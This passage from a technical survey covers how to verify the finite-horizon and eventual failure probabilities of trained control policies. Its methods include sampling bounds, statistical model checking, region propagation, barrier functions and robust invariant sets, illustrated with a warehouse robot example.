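The fraction on the right is the share of failures among the runs from $s^*$ that are no longer undecided at step $H$. The tester does not know which state is $s^*$, but the largest such share over all undecided states is an upper bound for $M$. By the same argument, the smallest share is a lower bound for the eventual probability in every undecided state. *Sound Value Iteration* puts these two values into the gap formula to bound the eventual probability from the starting state. The method works once every undecided state has a positive probability of leaving the undecided states within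 $H$ steps.

For the warehouse at step 100, the eventual probability from S lies between 5.7% and 20% under policy A and between 6.7% and 60% under policy B. Both intervals are entirely above 5%, and the lower bound passes 5% at step 85 for policy A and at step 73 for policy B. The recursion used to pass both policies in the 100-step test is therefore enough to reject them if the same limit applies to the eventual probability.

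## Estimating the two probabilities from sampled runs

The recursion and the graph searches both need the whole induced chain. A tester who has only a simulator, a physical robot or a vendor's policy behind an interface can still run the policy and count failures. These counts bound the finite-horizon probability without the tester knowing the environment's transitions. To bound the eventual probability from above, the tester must also assume something about the chain.

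### Counting failures

Suppose the tester runs $n$ independent episodes of $H$ steps, and $k$ of them end in a failure. Each episode is like the toss of a coin that shows "failure" with probability $h_H(s)$, so $k$ follows a binomial distribution. Clopper and Pearson's exact upper bound, published in 1934, is the probability $\bar p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a chance of only $\delta$:

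$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\,\bar p^{\,j}(1-\bar p)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the true value of $h_H(s)$. If none of the $n$ episodes fails, the bound is $\bar p = 1-\delta^{1/n}$. At 95% confidence, 59 episodes without a failure give a bound of 4.95%, just enough to support the claim "at most 5% within $H$ steps".

Policy B meets the warehouse's 5% limit, with a collision probability of 2.87% within 100 steps. But the probability that it completes 59 100-step episodes in a row without a collision is only $0.9713^{59}$, or 18%, so the 59-episode test would reject this acceptable policy 82% of the time. A tester can lower this rate by allowing some failures, but the test then needs more episodes.

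GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, work out these budgets for companies that receive a trained policy as a black box. The first two columns below are their figures for a 5% limit at 90% confidence, and the last applies them to the warehouse:

| Failures allowed | Episodes needed | Chance that policy B passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 27% |
| 1 | 77 | 35% |
| 5 | 184 | 57% |
| 10 | 306 | 73% |
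| 20 | 538 | 90% |
| 50 | 1,202 | over 99% |

Passing takes more episodes when a policy's true failure probability is closer to the limit. GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each policy and noise setting, and counted an episode as a failure if the policy missed its task or exceeded a safety budget. One policy for a simulated car failed in 4.60% of episodes without added noise, but it did not pass because the upper bound on its failure probability was 5.10%. The bound was this high partly because the certificate had to hold for nine noise settings at once, so each setting got a ninth of the permitted error. For a single setting, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed.

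GS and colleagues also suggest starting with few episodes and adding more while a pass remains feasible. However, the exact bound applies only if the tester fixed the number of episodes in advance. A policy with a failure probability of exactly 5% has a 9.9% chance of completing 45 episodes without a failure. If the tester responds to a single failure by extending the test to 77 episodes, the chance of a pass rises to 14.5%, above the permitted 10%. Sequential tests avoid this problem by fixing the stopping rule beforehand.

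The episodes must also be independent. GS and colleagues reset the simulator to a freshly drawn state before each one. Episodes on a physical robot are not independent if its wheels wear down from one episode to the next.

### After the last step

Without assumptions about the chain, $H$-step episodes cannot bound the probability of failure after step $H$, however many are sampled. Two processes can behave identically up to step $H$, with one failing at step $H+1$ and the other never failing. Their $H$-step episodes have the same distribution, so no statistical test on those episodes can distinguish them. The supply run from the previous section is an example, since its first possible crash comes at step 151.

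Short episodes give a lower bound on the eventual probability of failure, because a run that has failed by step $H$ has failed for good. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) state the general condition in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*. Finite runs can give a guaranteed minimum for a policy's performance over an unlimited run only if extending a run never lowers its score. Reaching a goal meets this condition, but staying safe does not, since a run that has been safe so far can still fail at the next step. Finite runs can therefore show that a policy eventually succeeds often enough, or that it eventually fails too often, but not that it eventually fails rarely enough.

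### Arrows that nobody has seen

If the tester can observe the robot's state and knows that the chain is stationary, short episodes do carry information about later steps, because the robot keeps returning to the same states. Fifty-nine collision-free episodes of policy B contain about 1,700 passes through W2, so the collision risk per pass is at most 0.18% at 95% confidence.

This is enough to bound the finite-horizon probability, because a small change in the risk per pass changes that probability only slightly. But the eventual probability from S depends on whether the risk is exactly zero, which a bound of 0.18% cannot establish.

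A single recorded collision proves that the transition from W2 to U exists, so failure is possible from every state with a path to W2. Proving that failure is impossible is harder, because the tester has to rule out every transition that might lead to it, including those that no run has used. A transition with probability $p$ goes unobserved in $n$ visits to its starting state with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of observing it at least once, the tester needs 2,995 visits if $p = 0.001$ and about three million if $p = 0.000001$. A tester who does not know $p$ cannot tell how many visits are needed.

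### No budget fits every environment

In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) formalize this difficulty as an impossibility theorem. They consider a fixed policy in a finite environment with unknown transition probabilities, where a tester can only sample transitions. The tester must certify almost-sure reachability, meaning that the process reaches a given target set with probability 1.

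The certificate is a ranking supermartingale, a tool that researchers also use for continuous states when they know the model. It assigns each state a rank $V(s) \ge 0$ such that, outside the target, the rank falls on average by at least some fixed amount $\kappa > 0$ at every step:

$$V(s) \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s,s')\,V(s') + \kappa.$$

Because the rank cannot drop below zero, the process cannot stay outside the target forever. In a finite chain, such a ranking exists exactly when the process reaches the target with probability 1 from every state.

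The target can be any set. A certificate is desirable when the target is a goal, but when the target is the unsafe set, it proves that failure is certain. For policy B's loop with U as the target, one valid certificate ranks each state by the expected number of steps until a collision, which is 2,000 for W1, 1,999 for W2 and 0 for U. The full warehouse chain has no certificate for this target, because a docked robot never reaches U.

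The proof of impossibility uses three states. The process starts in $q_0$ and moves to $q_1$ with probability $1-p$. From $q_1$ it moves to the target $q_2$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise stays where it is. As long as $\varepsilon$ is positive, it reaches $q_2$ with probability 1. Until the learning algorithm has seen the move from $q_1$ to $q_2$, however, its data look the same as data from an environment where $q_1$ leads only to itself and no certificate exists. One way to miss the move is to enter $q_1$ on the first step and stay there for the other $N-1$ samples, which happens with probability $(1-p)(1-\varepsilon)^{N-1}$. For this to be at most $\delta$, the number of samples must satisfy

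$$N \;\ge\; 1 + \frac{\log\bigl(\delta/(1-p)\bigr)}{\log(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With $p=0$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, this gives 2,996 samples, one to enter $q_1$ and 2,995 visits there. The bound grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, even though the environment still has three states. Akshay and colleagues conclude that no sample budget that depends only on the number of states, the number of actions and the desired confidence is enough, in every environment, to learn a certificate or to check one that someone else proposes.

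One step in the proof assumes that an algorithm can output a correct certificate only after seeing the rare move. But the ranks 2, 1 and 0 satisfy the definition in this example for every positive $\varepsilon$, because some average decrease always exists, so an algorithm could output them without seeing that move. The argument holds if the certificate must also include the size of the decrease, $\kappa$. The ranks of $q_1$ and $q_2$ must then differ by at least $\kappa/\varepsilon$, and no guess made in advance achieves that for every positive $\varepsilon$. The result about checking holds without this change, because the ranks 2, 1 and 0 are valid if $\varepsilon$ is positive and invalid if it is zero, and no fixed number of samples can distinguish these two cases.

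### Knowing the smallest probability

The obstacle disappears if the tester knows a lower bound $p_{\min} > 0$ on the probability of every possible transition. A run from a state $D$ steps from the target then reaches it within $D$ steps with probability at least $p_{\min}^D$. The tester can therefore calculate beforehand how many episodes of that length to sample in order to observe a path to the target.

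Seeing a path is not yet a certificate, because the ranks also depend on the transition probabilities. Akshay and colleagues estimate these from samples and compute the expected number of steps to the target in the estimated model. This expected hitting time falls by exactly 1 per step on average in that model. Let $V_{\max}$ be its largest value, and let $\eta$ be the total error of the estimated probabilities, added up over all transitions. In the true environment, the average decrease is then at least

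$$1 - \eta\,V_{\max},$$

so the certificate carries over whenever $\eta < 1/V_{\max}$. With a known $p_{\min}$ the tester can bound $V_{\max}$ in advance by $D/(p_{\min}/2)^D$, once $\eta$ is at most $p_{\min}/2$. The resulting sample budget grows exponentially with $D$, and Akshay and colleagues leave open whether it has to.

In policy B's loop, $D$ is 2 and $p_{\min}$ is 0.001, so the advance bound on the hitting time is 8 million steps, while the true value is 2,000. The condition on $\eta$ is also stricter than necessary. It requires the estimated collision risk per pass to be between 0.0008 and 0.00133, but the certificate is valid for any positive estimate below 0.002.

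The sufficient condition was also conservative in experiments. Akshay and colleagues computed certificates for seven small models, changed the transition probabilities slightly and checked whether the certificates still held. All seven did, with an average decrease of at least 0.5 in every state, but the sufficient condition held for only four. In a model with 100 states, one rare transition raised $V_{\max}$ to about 10,667 steps, so the guaranteed decrease was −105.7 while the actual decrease was 0.958. The errors came from deliberate changes rather than sampling, so the experiments do not show how many samples a tester would need.

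### Statistical model checking

In statistical model checking, a program samples runs, checks whether the property holds for each one, and uses the results to draw a statistical conclusion about the probability. If the property has a step limit, each run is finite and the program needs no information about the chain. For an unlimited property, the program also needs a rule for when to stop a run that has not yet failed. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) reports that the first method proposed for unlimited properties was incorrect.

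*Statistical verification of probabilistic properties with unbounded until* (Younes, Clarke and Zuliani, 2010) describes two solutions, one of which uses the transition graph. If the safe-forever set is known, a run can be stopped as soon as it fails or enters that set. Each run is then classified as either failed or safe, so the binomial bound applies directly to the eventual probability.

For policy B, the program would stop each run at U or D, after 1,201 steps on average. Three collisions in ten runs are enough to reject a 5% limit at 95% confidence, and policy B produces at least three with probability 99%. Ten runs, or about 12,000 simulation steps, are therefore almost certain to show that policy B exceeds the limit. A tester who does not use the graph cannot show this with 100-step episodes, but can with these longer runs if they know that a docked robot is safe forever.

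The other solution needs no graph. After every step, the program has a small probability of ending the run, like the random switch-off behind discounting. The uncorrected share of failed runs would therefore estimate the discounted probability instead of the eventual one, so the program has to correct for the runs it cut short. Daca and colleagues point out that the method is guaranteed to converge only if the tester knows the chain's second-largest eigenvalue. Computing that eigenvalue is as hard as the original problem.

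A related approach replaces the unlimited property with a limited one. Basu, Ghosh and He (2009) choose a step limit long enough for the two probabilities to be close, and *Unbounded-2-bounded* describes a version that finds the limit automatically before estimating the probability. The limit has to suit the system because the gap between the two probabilities closes at different rates in different chains.

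The method of Daca and colleagues requires only $p_{\min}$. Their program monitors a single run for a group of states that the run keeps revisiting without leaving. If the group is not a closed class, at least one of its states has a transition out of the group. After $k$ visits to each state, the probability that the run has missed this transition every time is at most $(1-p_{\min})^k$. When this bound is small enough, the program classifies the group as closed and counts the run as one that will never fail.

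A run can pass through several such groups before it reaches a closed one, and the program could mistake any of them for closed. It therefore allows an error probability of $\delta/2$ for the first group, $\delta/4$ for the second and so on, which keeps the total below $\delta$. Apart from sampling error, the estimated eventual probability is then at most $\delta$ too low and never too high.

In policy B's loop, with $p_{\min} = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the program needs about 3,690 passes before it declares W1 and W2 a closed class. The robot collides before then in 97.5% of working runs, so the estimate converges to 58.5%, close to the true 60%. If the tester wrongly believes that no transition has a probability below 0.01, the program stops after about 370 passes. At that point the robot has not collided in 69% of working runs, so the estimate converges to 18%. The program cannot detect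 the error, because most of its runs look exactly like runs in a closed loop.

The method works best when runs reach small closed classes quickly. On one benchmark with more than a quadrillion states, Daca and colleagues' program took 31 seconds, while PRISM's numerical analysis and the methods that need the graph ran out of time. On an artificial chain of 39 states that produces many false candidates, the program timed out, while the numerical analysis took 2 seconds. Small values of $p_{\min}$ also slow the program. In one family of benchmarks, its running time rose from 23 to 570 seconds as $p_{\min}$ fell from 0.0000076 to 0.00000047.

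Daca and colleagues consider $p_{\min}$ a light assumption, because a tester can often read it off a model's description without building the chain. Whether it is light for a frozen neural policy depends on how the policy picks its actions. Under a greedy policy, the induced chain keeps the environment's transition probabilities. If the policy samples its actions, those probabilities are multiplied by the policy's action probabilities. In the warehouse variant with a shortcut, this reduces a collision probability of 0.1 to about 0.0000045 per visit to W2, and the tester would need some 660,000 visits to have a 95% chance of seeing the transition to U.

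### Models learned from data

Instead of judging each run separately, a tester can pool all the recorded transitions and estimate the chain itself. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build an interval model, in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities. If the data contain $N$ uses of an action in a state, the range extends on either side of the estimate by

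$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}},$$

where $\delta_T$ is the permitted error for one transition. These errors add up to the permitted error for the whole model, so the true environment lies within all the ranges with the chosen confidence. The program then computes the worst probability that any model within the ranges allows. Galesloot and colleagues use the result to restrict the actions of a new policy, but a tester can evaluate a frozen policy with the same model.

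The ranges are wide relative to the probabilities being estimated when those probabilities are small. Suppose a log of policy A contains 10,000 passes through W2, with 10 collisions and 20 dockings, and the tester knows that 60% of robots go to work. With $\delta_T = 0.01$, each range extends 1.6 percentage points either way. The collision risk could then be as high as 1.7% and the docking probability almost zero, so the worst case for the eventual probability from S is close to 60%, about what it would be with no data on W2. Exact binomial ranges from the same log put the collision risk at no more than 0.21% and the docking probability at no less than 0.10%. The worst case falls to about 40%, still twice the true value of 20%. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that tighter intervals are possible and chose theirs for simplicity.

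Their guarantee also assumes that the tester already knows which transitions exist. Every existing transition gets a range above zero, every other transition gets a probability of exactly zero, and the data determine only the endpoints of the ranges. For policy B, this assumption is enough to determine the eventual probability from W1 and W2, because the graph search gives it the value 1 without any recorded runs.

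Without a known graph, the tester can treat all unexplained probability as dangerous. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, use such a rule to bound the probability of reaching a target. They take a cautious low estimate for each transition they have seen and, for the upper bound, assume that the rest of the probability leads straight to the target. With an unsafe target, the dock shows what goes wrong. If the data leave a share $c$ of its probability unexplained, the upper bound $U_D$ satisfies

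$$U_D = (1-c)\,U_D + c,$$

and the only solution is 1 for every positive $c$. A robot could sit in the dock for a billion steps, and the upper bound on its eventual collision probability would still be 100%. To lower it, the program has to declare the dock a closed class, which again requires $p_{\min}$.

Palasamudram and colleagues do not assume a known $p_{\min}$. Their program starts with a guess of 1/2 and halves it at each stage, while collecting more data and tightening its error limits. The guess eventually becomes low enough, and with probability 1 the program finds only optimal policies from some later stage on. This guarantee is about the limit and does not give a tester a stopping point. For policy B, the guess first drops below 0.001 in the tenth stage, but a tester who does not know the collision risk cannot tell from the data that the ninth stage was too early to stop.

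## Neural policies whose states cannot be enumerated

The methods described so far work on systems with finitely many states, where a program can list the states or sampled runs can return to them. But many trained policies control systems with continuous states. For example, a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead are real numbers, so the car may never be in exactly the same state twice.

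Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes*, define a general model for such systems. In place of a transition matrix it has a kernel $P_\pi(x,A)$, which gives the probability of moving from state $x$ into a set of states $A$. Both failure probabilities keep their definitions, and the recursion for the finite-horizon probability has an integral instead of a sum:

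$$h_{k+1}(x) = \int h_k(y)\,P_\pi(x,dy).$$

A computer cannot store a separate value for each of infinitely many states. For a finite horizon, a program can group the states into regions and track them from step to step. The tester has no finite graph to search for the eventual probability, so they need either a set of states that the system never leaves or a function that bounds the risk from every state.

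### Following regions instead of states

An early method for neural policies that choose their actions at random appears in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Bacci and Parker. Their environments are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy's softmax probabilities. The program starts with the region of possible initial states and repeats three operations on every region it finds:

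1. It bounds the probability of each action over the region. An optimiser finds the highest and lowest score that the network can give the action there. An action's softmax probability is greatest when its own score is highest and the others are lowest, so bounds on the scores give bounds on the probabilities.
2. If the two bounds for some action are too far apart, it splits the region and tries again on the pieces.
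3. For each piece and each action, it encloses all the possible next states in a new region.

After a chosen number of rounds, the program has an interval model like the one Galesloot and colleagues build from data, except that the ranges come from grouping different states. The recursion then gives the highest failure probability that the ranges allow, which the true probability cannot exceed.

Bacci and Parker tested the method on three tasks with small networks of two hidden layers. In the first, a paddle has to keep a ball bouncing. In the second, a car must not run into the car ahead, and in the third, the policy balances a pole. The numbers of steps are typically the largest that the program could check in three hours. To save time, it can merge a new region into an earlier one that contains it. A selection of the results:

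| Task | Steps | Regions | Bound on failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | boxes, merged | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | boxes, not merged | 0.006 | 91 min |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | octagons, merged | 0 | 33 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | coarse boxes, merged | 0.62 | 29 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | fine octagons, merged | 0.078 | 60 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | fine octagons, not merged | 0.031 | 152 min |
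| Pole balancing | 6 | coarse boxes, merged | 0.057 | 71 min |

Using octagons, the method proves that the ball never stops bouncing within 20 steps, but with merged boxes it gives an upper bound of 63% on the probability that the ball stops. In cruise control, the method can show that the policy meets a 5% limit only if the regions are fine and the program does not merge them. An upper bound above the limit is therefore no evidence that a policy is unsafe. The method gives no valid lower bound, although sampled runs can provide one.

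The bounds get looser with every step because each new region encloses the previous region's excess as well as the true states. Suppose a state has two coordinates and each step rotates it by 45 degrees about the origin. A square of possible states then stays the same size. A program that stores only upright boxes must enclose the tilted square in a box 1.41 times as wide, and at the next step it rotates and encloses that larger box. After 20 steps, its box is 1,024 times as wide as the true square. Octagons also have diagonal sides, so in this example they can represent the square exactly at every step.

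Errors in the probabilities accumulate too. Suppose W2 in the warehouse stands for a region of positions. The collision risk is 0.001 where the robot actually passes, but up to 0.01 elsewhere in the region. The program has to use 0.01 for every pass. Its bound for policy B exceeds 5% at step 19, while the true probability doesn't exceed 5% until step 175. At step 100 the bound is 23% and the true value is 2.9%. If the horizon is unlimited, even a tiny overestimate can make the bound useless, because the eventual probability depends on whether the risk is exactly zero.

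Marzari and colleagues describe how the excess also grows with the horizon in a related 2021 method that propagates regions through a network and its environment. Splitting the regions more finely reduces the excess but increases the number of regions. Without merging, the finest cruise-control model had 16,899 regions after seven steps.

### When the region stops growing

Following regions of states can also prove safety for all time if the regions eventually stop changing. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) defines "certified safe to horizon $H$" separately for finite $H$ and for $H=\infty$. The systems it studies are deterministic, and a certificate covers every run from every permitted starting state, so it proves that the failure probability is 0.

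For a finite horizon, the regions must avoid the unsafe set through step $H$. They must also cover the motion between control steps, because a car can hit something between two moments at which it is safe. For all time, there is one more condition. Let $R_k$ be the region that encloses every possible state after $k$ steps. If

$$R_{k+1} \subseteq R_k$$

for some $k$, every later region also lies inside $R_k$, because a smaller set of states cannot lead to a larger set of successors. No later step can then bring a new danger. If the regions never meet this condition within the computing budget, the certificate covers only the steps that the program has checked.

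The policies in this work are networks that convert exactly into logic circuits. Each circuit divides the continuous states into finitely many cells and assigns one fixed action to each, so the program does not have to bound a network's output over a region. If a region touches the unsafe set, the program searches for other actions to avoid it. It may have to go back several steps, since braking just before a collision is too late for a fast car. It then changes the actions in the affected cells and verifies the repaired policy, because the old verification does not apply to it.

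In cruise control, Kresse and colleagues repaired five trained policies with a budget of 200 steps. Within that budget, every run met the condition for all time. Verification and repair together took about 19 seconds when the program was given only the unsafe set, and about 2 seconds when it was also given the states from which braking cannot prevent a collision.

Their second task, a simulated docking manoeuvre, comes from a verification competition that sets a horizon of 40 steps. No entry in 2025 could certify the full set of starting states. Kresse and colleagues certified all three of their policies on a larger set, following the regions for more than 850 steps until all of them had reached the docking area. One policy had been safe in only 75.9% of simulated runs before the repair, which changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. The certification counts a run as safe once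 it has reached the goal, so it would cover only the approach if a docked craft could drift away again.

In the third task, a car steers past two obstacles. The original policy completed 1,000 simulated runs without a collision, which puts its failure probability below 0.3% at 95% confidence for starts drawn in the same way. But the program found a possible collision at the third step. The policy was certified after a repair that took 42 seconds and changed 39 cells. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the sampled runs missed a rare collision or the enclosing regions were too large, so the repair does not prove that the original policy could crash.

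A single simulated run can settle the eventual question if a deterministic system is also stable. Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026), in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, study robot motions that depend only on the current position and converge to one target $x^*$. They assume that every point within a distance $\eta$ of the target is safe and that the time needed to get that close is finite and computable. If the distance shrinks exponentially, standard constants from the stability proof, $\alpha$, $c_1$ and $c_2$, give this time as

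$$T_{\text{fin}}(x_0) = \frac{2}{\alpha}\ln\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{c_2/c_1}\;\lVert x_0-x^*\rVert}{\eta}\right).$$

A run that is safe until $T_{\text{fin}}$ is safe forever, because after that it stays within $\eta$ of the target. For example, if a run starts 2 metres from the target, the safe distance is 0.1 metres, $\alpha = 1$ per second and $\sqrt{c_2/c_1}=2$, the tester needs to simulate only 7.4 seconds. Halving the safe distance adds 1.4 seconds.

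The result requires a guarantee that the system reaches the safe area around the target by a known time $T_{\text{fin}}$ and stays there. A proof of convergence without a known rate does not supply $T_{\text{fin}}$, and continuing random disturbances may push the system out of the area again. For complicated motions, Vats and colleagues train a second network to approximate the worst safety margin along each run, and an error in that network can make an unsafe starting state look safe.

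### A function that does not rise on average

For random systems, a tester can replace the regions with a barrier function, which assigns each state a number that bounds its risk. Let $B$ satisfy three conditions:

$$B(x) \ge 0 \ \text{ everywhere}, \qquad B(x) \ge 1 \ \text{ on unsafe states}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,[B(X_{t+1}) \mid X_t = x] \le B(x).$$

A random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value is a supermartingale. Ville's inequality states that a non-negative supermartingale $M_t$ that starts at $M_0$ ever reaches a level $\lambda > 0$ with probability at most $M_0/\lambda$. A run that enters the unsafe set brings $B$ to at least 1, so setting $\lambda = 1$ gives

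$$h_\infty(s) \le \Pr\Bigl(\sup_t B(X_t) \ge 1 \,\Big|\, X_0 = s\Bigr) \le B(s).$$

The bound also has a short direct proof. The expected value of $B$ after $H$ steps is at most $B(s)$. The chain never leaves an unsafe state, so every run that has failed by then contributes at least 1 to this average, and every other run contributes at least 0. So $h_H(s) \le B(s)$ for every $H$, and therefore also in the limit.

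Policy A has such a function, with values 0.2 at S, 1/3 at W1 and W2, 0 at D and 1 at U. These are its eventual collision probabilities, and no valid function can have smaller values. Under policy B, every valid function must be at least 1 at W1 and W2, so no barrier can certify the loop as safe.

With continuous states, the tester usually looks for $B$ among polynomials or neural networks. The conditions on $B$ concern only one step, so the tester does not need to follow regions over time. But they must hold at every state, and checking a few thousand sampled states does not prove that they do. Marzari and colleagues point out that if $B$ is a neural network, verifying it becomes a separate problem.

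Xue (2024), in *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems*, considers the third condition too demanding for many applications. A weaker version, known as a $c$-martingale, allows the expected value to rise by up to $c$ at each step:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[B(X_{t+1}) \mid X_t = x] \le B(x) + c, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad h_H(s) \le B(s) + cH.$$

The proof is the same as before, except that the average can now grow by $c$ in each of the $H$ steps. Xue derives this bound as one case of a theorem that also allows the function to grow by a fixed factor per step.

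For an example, suppose the warehouse robot follows the centre line of an aisle. Let $x$ be its position across the aisle in metres, with 0 on the line, and let a collision occur if $|x|$ exceeds 1. At each step the controller halves the deviation and a random disturbance $w_t$ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 centimetre pushes the robot sideways:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + w_t.$$

The function $B(x)=x^2$ is non-negative and exceeds 1 in a collision. Its expected next value is $0.25x^2 + 0.0001$, so it rises by at most $c = 0.0001$. If the robot starts 10 centimetres off the line, $B(s) = 0.01$ and

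$$h_H(s) \le 0.01 + 0.0001\,H.$$

The collision probability is therefore at most 2% within 100 steps, and the robot meets the 5% limit for any horizon up to 400 steps. The bound is 11% at 1,000 steps and reaches 100% at 9,900 steps, where it no longer rules anything out. With a smaller $c$ the bound reaches 100% later, but for any positive $c$ it places no limit on the eventual probability.

### What persistent noise allows

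The eventual collision probability in the aisle depends on the largest possible disturbance, which neither $B$ nor $c$ contains. If no push exceeds 50 centimetres, a robot within 1 metre of the line is still within 1 metre after the next step, because half of 1 metre, plus 50 centimetres, is 1 metre. The eventual probability is then 0. If pushes of every size up to 51 centimetres are possible, seven pushes close to that size in the same direction take the robot out of the aisle from any starting position. This sequence has a positive probability and the robot runs forever, so the eventual probability is 1. Both disturbances can have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, which gives them the same finite bound.

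Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove the general condition. They assume that the next state is a known, continuous function $f(x,d)$ of the current state $x$ and a disturbance $d$, and that disturbances are drawn independently from one distribution. The set of possible disturbances is known, closed and bounded, and every part of it has positive probability. The safe set is also closed and bounded. Under these assumptions, some starting state has a positive probability of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set, a non-empty set that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. A robust invariant set is the continuous counterpart of a closed class.

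A system that starts in a robust invariant set inside the safe set never leaves it, which proves one half of the claim. For the other half, suppose that the safe set contains no robust invariant set. Then from every safe state, some sequence of disturbances leads to failure, because otherwise the states reachable from some safe state, together with their limit points, would form a robust invariant set. Since $f$ is continuous, slightly different disturbances also lead to failure, and together these sequences have positive probability. Because the safe set is closed and bounded, there is a fixed number of steps within which the system fails with at least some fixed positive probability, whichever safe state it starts from. As in a finite chain, the system therefore eventually fails with probability one.

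The choice of noise model therefore decides the eventual verdict. Engineers often use a normal distribution, which gives arbitrarily large pushes a positive probability. No safe set of positions in the aisle can withstand such noise, and the eventual collision probability is 1. With a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, however, the walls are about 87 standard deviations away, and the expected time to a collision is too long to matter in practice. The normal distribution is not a credible description of pushes that large, so the eventual verdict here depends more on the noise formula than on the robot.

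The same reasoning applies to a power network described by Tkachev and colleagues, in which two towns each have a wind farm and an energy store and share a nuclear plant. Production and demand vary randomly from day to day. Suppose failure means an empty store, and on any day there is a positive probability that demand exceeds total supply by at least some fixed amount. A long enough run of such days empties a store of any size, so a shortage is eventually certain. A larger store lowers only the finite-horizon probability of a shortage.

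Tkachev and colleagues also claim to give the first comprehensive study of reachability without a time limit in this general setting, where the policy has not yet been fixed. They rewrite the probability of eventually reaching the target as a total cost over a modified process, which lets them extend an existing theory of total costs to reachability.

### Certifying all time from samples

Wu and colleagues' condition suggests a way to certify infinite-time safety when the distribution of the disturbances is unknown. Their program first computes a robust invariant set $S$ inside the safe set, so the system can never fail once it is in $S$. Computing $S$ requires only the dynamics and the range of the disturbances. The program then uses sampled disturbances to find starting states outside $S$ from which the system probably reaches $S$ without failing.

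For the second part, the program looks for a function $g$ that is at most 0 on unsafe states and grows by a factor of at least $\gamma > 1$ at each step outside $S$, for every disturbance in the sample. If $g$ is at least $\beta > 0$ at the start and cannot exceed $G$ in the safe set outside $S$, it can keep growing for only a limited number of steps before the system has to be in $S$. That number is

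$$K = \lfloor \log_\gamma (G/\beta) \rfloor + 1.$$

A new disturbance may break the growth condition, but with confidence $1-\delta$ this happens with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. The system therefore stays safe forever with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^K$. The sample size must be at least

$$M \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Bigl(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + m\Bigr),$$

where $m$ is the number of coefficients that the program adjusts. With 16 coefficients, $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and 99.9% confidence, this comes to 1,528 samples.

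The exponent $K$ counts only the steps needed to reach $S$, so the guarantee does not weaken as the system keeps running. In one two-dimensional example, the program certified that a starting state is safe forever with probability at least 94%. An earlier method with the same $\varepsilon$ but no invariant set guarantees safety for $H$ steps with a probability of only $0.97^H$, which is under 5% at 100 steps.

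Wu and colleagues tested nine systems and measured what share of the safe set they could certify. Three of them show how much the results vary:

| System | Robust invariant set | Safe forever with probability at least 80% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional, noise grows with distance from the centre | 10% | 43% | 74% |
| Two interacting species | 67% | 89% | 92% |
| Six-dimensional | 6.5% | 19% | 73% |

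In all nine systems, the region with a guarantee of at least 80% was larger than the region that a worst-case method could certify against every possible disturbance. These guarantees are weak by the warehouse's standard. An eventual failure probability of at most 5% requires $(1-\varepsilon)^K \ge 0.95$. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$, only states with $K=1$ satisfy this. For $K=15$, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.0034, which would raise the sample size with 16 coefficients to about 13,400.

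This is consistent with the theorem of Akshay and colleagues that no fixed number of samples is enough to certify every unknown environment, because here the tester knows the dynamics and the full range of the disturbances, and so knows which transitions are possible. If the true range is wider than the assumed one, $S$ may not be invariant, and the guarantee for all time fails even if every sampled disturbance lay within the assumed range.

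The assumptions also exclude many neural policies. The implementation requires polynomial dynamics, so it cannot directly handle a network with ReLU units. The theorem requires a continuous closed loop. A network that outputs a steering angle can satisfy this, but the theorem does not cover a greedy policy that switches between "brake" and "accelerate", because the next state jumps at the switching point.

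## Choosing a criterion, setting the threshold and reporting the result

Policy B has a 2.9% probability of a collision within 100 steps and a 60% probability of one eventually. Both figures are correct. Which one the warehouse should use to decide whether to deploy the robot depends on how long the robot will run the policy, how bad a failure would be and how far people can trust the model.

### When the work has an end

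Many jobs end, and developers regularly replace trained policies with newer ones. If the owner of policy B withdraws it after 100 steps, the collisions that would have followed never happen, so 2.9% is the right figure. Baheri and Wei (2026) use this kind of criterion in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*. They bound the probability of irreversible harm before the task ends for AI agents, here language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools.

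Persistent noise is another reason to prefer a finite horizon. If random disturbances can push the system out of every safe region, as with Talele and Byl's walker, eventual failure is certain. A 5% limit on the probability of eventual failure would then rule out every controller for the walker, and comparing those probabilities would not show which controller was best.

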